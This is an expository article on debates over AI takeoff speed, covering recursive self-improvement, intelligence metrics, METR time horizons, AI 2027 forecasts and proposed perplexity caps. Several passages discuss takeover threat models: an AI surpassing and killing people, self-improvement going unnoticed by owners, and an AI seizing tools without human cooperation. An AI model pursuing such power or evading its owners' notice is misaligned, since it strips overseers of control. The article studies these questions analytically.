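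Hanson attributed much of the difference in ability between people and chimpanzees to culture, which lets people keep and share what others have learned. If he is right, much of the gap comes from a gain that a species can make only once, and AI trained on human writing starts with it. Evolution on Earth is also a biased sample, since only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to study the question.

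Yudkowsky also argued that large groups of people combine their intelligence badly. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. In the comments, Yudkowsky said that teams of up to about five people scale "pretty well by human standards", but that the returns become very poor in groups of a hundred or more. One reader objected that thousands of people at the physics laboratory CERN do experiments that no small team could. Another argued that if groups are smarter than their members, an AI's own work will dominate its improvement only once it outperforms the whole community of people improving it. That would happen later than the AI matching one researcher, though perhaps not much later if Yudkowsky was right about large groups.

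Yudkowsky called the reinvestment question an open problem because nobody had formally modelled smarter minds designing still smarter ones. Hanson had modelled an economy with cheap human-level machines, but his model left out increases in intelligence. Fermi could calculate which layer of bricks would make his pile critical because he understood neutrons, but researchers had no comparable understanding of thought. Yudkowsky hoped at best to learn whether the return is above or below 1. He wanted each side to write down its return curves and say which ones were already inconsistent with the historical record.

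### The debate after large trained models

Yudkowsky and Hanson first argued over modern AI in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The program had learned Go by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because a simple design had overtaken centuries of human knowledge. He admitted that he had not foreseen how fast the original AlphaGo would progress, and wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about how many tools a general mind needs.

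Large language models are a better test because they are general. They do not fit either forecast very well.

| | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ability | A few deep insights into design | A large stock of tools and knowledge | A fairly simple learning method applied to a vast stock of text |
| Who leads | One project, far ahead | Nobody by very much | A few large companies, months apart |
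| Speed | Hours or weeks | An economy that doubles within months | Years of fast progress in AI, with ordinary economic growth |

One kind of neural network, trained in much the same way, now writes software, translates poems and proves theorems. That counts against Hanson's idea that each ability needs its own tools. But the network has to learn from a large part of what people have written, which is the stock of knowledge he thought mattered. Methods also spread between companies, as he expected. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these networks, in 2017, and other companies adopted it within a couple of years.

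AI companies also built the models without the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2008 he had criticised people who hoped to build a mind without understanding how minds work, and the companies have gone a long way towards doing that. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected the technology to become. He still expects an AI to far surpass people once it is capable enough.

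Hanson wrote about the subject again that same month, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He still thought the foom story needed several unlikely assumptions. One system would have to find a way of improving itself that others lacked, the method would have to work across a very wide range of tasks, and the system's owners would have to not notice.

The record so far is weak evidence on whether gains in intelligence lead to further gains, because people made most of the improvements. As AI takes over more of this work, the company whose models contribute most to their own improvement should start to pull ahead of the others if Yudkowsky was right about recursion. If Hanson was right about copying and trade, its rivals should stay within months of it even as the whole field speeds up.

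## What later takeoff forecasts measure in place of intelligence

To judge whether one AI company is pulling ahead or the whole field is speeding up, most forecasters since 2014 have tracked quantities that should grow during a takeoff, such as world output, software efficiency or the length of the tasks an AI can finish, instead of trying to measure intelligence itself. These quantities are easier to check, mostly because each covers less than the word "intelligence" did.

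### Design effort and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom still treated intelligence as the quantity that grows. His formula is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Here "optimization power" means the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving a system, rather than Yudkowsky's measure of how improbably good an outcome is.

Suppose 20 researchers are improving a system with a recalcitrance of 10 researcher-years per point of intelligence, so it gains 2 points a year. Once the system can do the work of 20 researchers itself, the total effort has doubled and it gains 4 points a year, or still 2 if each point now takes twice as much work. Bostrom called this moment the crossover, because from then on the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. If recalcitrance then stays constant and the system's contribution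 rises in proportion to its intelligence, growth approaches an exponential.

Bostrom also sorted takeoffs by length. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts pointed out that it is generally unclear what has to happen for a takeoff to have occurred. Bostrom's formula has a similar problem because nobody knew what a point of intelligence was, so nobody could measure how many researcher-years it took to gain one.

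### World output

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by the growth of the world economy, which statisticians already estimate. Under his definition, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over a four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At the recent growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

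Christiano expects a slow takeoff in this sense. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. In his view, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then, whereas people who expect a fast takeoff think something will prevent this.

AI Impacts applied the same test to the past, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Growth became far faster during the Industrial Revolution, but the test still counts that change as slow because growth passed through the rates in between.

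Output is also an imperfect measure, because it can hide large differences in what AI can do. If people spend $100 on a basket of goods and AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper to produce, the basket then costs $55. If AI instead makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. The thousandfold difference barely changes the total because the unimproved half still costs $50.

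A more serious problem is that people might lose control of AI before growth accelerates, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in 2020. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone. In that case neither doubling would happen, and Christiano's test could not be applied. The test is useful for judging when AI will change the economy, but of little use for judging how capable an AI in a laboratory has become.

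### Software doublings

Tom Davidson first tried to measure takeoff by the share of human work that AI could do. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports, he predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

He later narrowed the question to AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. They use "software" to mean nearly everything except the hardware, including network designs, training methods and data.

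Later takeoff forecasts measure progress in doublings of software. Software has doubled if the same chips can run twice as many copies of every AI, or if the AIs' abilities have improved enough to help AI research as much as twice as many copies would. Speed and quality can then be compared by how much research each adds. Skill in art, friendship or politics counts only if it helps with that research.

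The main variable is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months two copies can run on the same hardware.

- If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress fizzles.
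- If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half. If each doubling continues to need 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the times sum to 8 months, by which point the model gives infinite progress.

As in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, the boundary is where each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the last, which corresponds to an r of 1. In general, each doubling takes

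2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. In terms of the growth equation, p = 2 − 1/r, so p exceeds 1 whenever r does. If the first doubling takes a month, the figures come out like this:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5 doublings |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 6 doublings |
| 1 | The same | 12 doublings |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | Infinite after 5.6 months |
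| 2.4 | 0.67 times | Infinite after 3 months |

The table includes 1.4 because it is Eth and Davidson's main empirical estimate of r. It is the median of an Epoch AI estimate, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4, that compared the efficiency of image-recognition programs between 2012 and 2022 with the number of researchers in the field. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested a value at least as high for language models. Eth and Davidson concluded that software progress would probably accelerate.

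The estimate is an advance on 1998, when Hanson asked for a figure and nobody had one. But its range includes values above and below 1, and the data cover training image classifiers rather than running automated researchers. Epoch also counted the people who had published relevant papers, without accounting for changes in how good they were as researchers.

Another difficulty is that computing power grew rapidly over the same decade, so researchers could run more and larger experiments every year. If those experiments produced much of the progress, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would get less from each extra hour of thought than the figure of 1.4 implies. Eth and Davidson discuss both this problem and the months it takes to train a new system. They think better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training, so neither obstacle need stop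 the acceleration.

The value of r may matter less at first than the debate over it suggests. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about thirtyfold in a year. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that this is similar to the current pace of AI progress, including hardware gains. Even a fizzle would be fast by most people's standards if it started from AI that could replace its own researchers.

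### The length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks that ranged from picking the right file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. They then gave 170 tasks to 13 AI models released since 2019. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a person takes on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model itself may finish much faster or slower than the person.

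The method resembles a chess rating, with tasks in place of opponents. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, its chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here b describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long as the one for 50 per cent, which makes b about 0.86. The best model of March 2025 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes. By this formula, it would succeed at 80 per cent of ten-minute tasks but about one in eight tasks that take a working day. Employers would often care more about the success rate on ten-minute tasks than about the 50 per cent horizon.

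Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best model of November 2026 would have had a horizon of about six hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had calculated that horizons would reach a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the newer trend continued, they would reach that length around September 2027.

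The unit is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on which people and tasks METR chooses. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, so the same AI has a much longer horizon when compared with contractors. The kind of task matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

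Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Good research requires choosing questions as well as answering them, so a time horizon measured on checkable tasks may overstate how much of an AI researcher's job a model can do.

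*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, since several tasks had few or no successful human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so the rate of growth is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

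Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different weakness in time horizons using data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people are not equal increases in difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate may therefore reflect uneven progress in ability, and the horizon can jump without a jump in ability.

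### Replacing a company's staff

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI could replace particular workers. It published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its later milestones describe what a leading AI company would choose:

- **Automated Coder:** the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
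- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.

These definitions leave it to the company to weigh one ability against another, so an AI with poor social skills still qualifies if the company would rather keep it than its staff. But no company actually faces that choice, because it can keep both. Observers have to guess which it would keep, and the company has reasons to overstate or understate the AI's value.

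At first the group used METR's horizons to estimate how much progress was needed to reach the Automated Coder. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon did. They added a method based on revenue and another, which they preferred, based on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. They find how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, then extend the trend. An uplift of 1.5, for example, would become 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

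The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which implied a later takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. But in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

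The forecasts changed much more in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent.

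Their reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The group converted this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times (80 per cent of a doubling, 2^0.8, is 1.74), five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI's share of the acceleration were the same, the speed-up from AI would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times.

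Outsiders can't do much to narrow the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves weight because METR had unusual access and faster AI R&D is close to the feedback that Good predicted, but it is weak evidence for moving a forecast by more than a year in under three months.

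### Which connections are on record

Some of these forecasters took ideas from the earlier writers. Eth and Davidson trace the intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper and also cite Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Davidson had earlier called their software scenario a "software-only singularity". In the acknowledgements to his *Takeoff speeds report*, he thanked Carl Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas". Shulman had contributed to the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which directly connects Davidson's model to that debate.

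Davidson also thanked Yudkowsky, Christiano, Muehlhauser, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for feedback. The earlier writers and the later forecasters therefore knew one another's work, though they didn't necessarily agree. Kwa and colleagues at METR cite Cotra's brain-based forecast, which had already related AI's impact to the length of tasks. They adapted their statistical method from item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests, so their measure comparing AI with people on software tasks comes partly from the same tradition as the IQ test.

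Other similarities may be coincidence. Christiano's doubling times resemble those Hanson used in 2008, but economists have long described growth this way. The Superhuman AI Researcher designs AI better than people can, which is what Good wanted from an ultraintelligent machine, but anyone thinking about machines that improve machines might arrive at that milestone without reading Good.

### Keeping the word or giving up the scale

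Yudkowsky still uses the older vocabulary of intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. A mind predicts when it guesses what it will see, and steers when it finds actions that lead to an outcome it has chosen. They define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem that leaves room for improvement on human performance.

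Steering is what Yudkowsky called optimization power in 2008, but it is not measured in bits. He and Soares do not need a number because their argument concerns machines that are better than people at nearly everything that matters for power. They also do not tie the argument to present benchmarks, because they think a machine that steers well enough is dangerous whatever its design, and that nobody can say in advance at what test score a machine becomes dangerous.

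Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, rejected the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They objected to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent, and cited Bostrom as an example of this view. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took people decades to adopt.

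Narayanan and Kapoor gave two reasons for dropping the intelligence scale that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had drawn from mouse to Einstein. They argued that intelligence is not well defined across species and cannot be measured along one line. More importantly, they thought that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People today have far more power than people did thousands of years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to human power similarly, as long as people stay in control of it.

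Yudkowsky inferred from humanity's success that a better mind would dominate people. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion because they credit that success to tools and institutions, which people can keep for themselves. The disagreement depends on whether an AI could build or take over the tools it needed without people's cooperation. Rejecting a single scale of intelligence does not settle this, since a machine might have very uneven abilities and still be good at acquiring power.

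In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared their view with *AI 2027* and explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two. By November 2026 they had nonetheless given more weight to the possibility of rapid progress. With Rishi Bommasani, they started a research organisation to study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the obstacles that slow AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They criticise the idea that a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles.

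This is similar to Max More's 1998 argument that a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of the people and companies around it. It applies to how soon society changes, and much less to how fast AI improves inside a company that has already reorganised around AI. Capabilities could go through a hard takeoff while most workplaces change slowly, at least for a while.

### Perplexity as a limit on superintelligence

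Choosing a measure became a practical problem for AI companies in late 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ".

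Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose it gives the four tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Taking minus the logarithm of each, to base 2, gives 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits of surprise. The average is 2.25 bits, which is the model's loss on this text, and

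perplexity = 2^2.25 ≈ 4.8.

The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about five equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a vast amount of data. Predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, since a good predictor can use short codes for whatever it expects. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their AI.

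He also published OpenAI's own scores on internal code that the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that models were beginning to solve open problems in mathematics by the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

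This small difference in the score came with an enormous change in what the models could do. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A company that set a limit at a loss of 0.70 today would not know which capabilities it was ruling out.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who had measured how loss falls with computing power while working with OpenAI in 2020, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which companies reward a model for good results in areas such as science and coding.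 He also thought loss was easy to game and that capping it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came after pretraining. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, while much of reinforcement learning teaches it to steer towards a result.

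Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes a longer gap of the same kind. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. Anyone relying on perplexity alone would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. After GPT-5.2, the loss began to fall quickly again.

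Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own code and may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model needs 1,000 bits to encode a text. If the text is split into 500 tokens, the loss is 2 bits per token and the perplexity is 4. If it is split into 400, the loss is 2.5 bits per token and the perplexity is about 5.7, although the model has predicted the text equally well. Scoring every model per character on an agreed text would remove this problem, but companies would then have to keep that text out of their training data.

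Most of these objections have close counterparts in the earlier disputes:

| Objection to perplexity | Similar objection to an earlier measure |
|---|---|
| It leaves out what a model learns after pretraining | IQ tests leave out social understanding |
| Two models with equal loss can differ greatly in ability | Two computers with equal power can run very different software |
| The score depends on the test text and the tokens | Universal intelligence depends on the reference machine |
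| Nobody knows which abilities a given loss will bring | Nobody knew what a machine with the brain's computing power would do |
| It has no mark for human level | Neither do optimization power and universal intelligence |

The last objection is especially damaging to Altman and Brockman's proposal because they want to limit how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next token. By that measure, AI became superhuman years before it could reliably write a working program. A limit on loss can slow companies down relative to one another's past models, but measuring how far AI exceeds people requires another test that people also take.

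Kaplan's article compares loss with an index of capabilities. The best-known public index of this kind, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. That score can reflect improvements from every stage of training. But someone has to choose the benchmarks, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's criticism of any single score for intelligence applies here too.

The two measures together give some idea of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open models overall, with a range from 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies are similar, which Ivanov was unsure of, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed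 of progress. The slowdown might be much smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and effort into the later stages.
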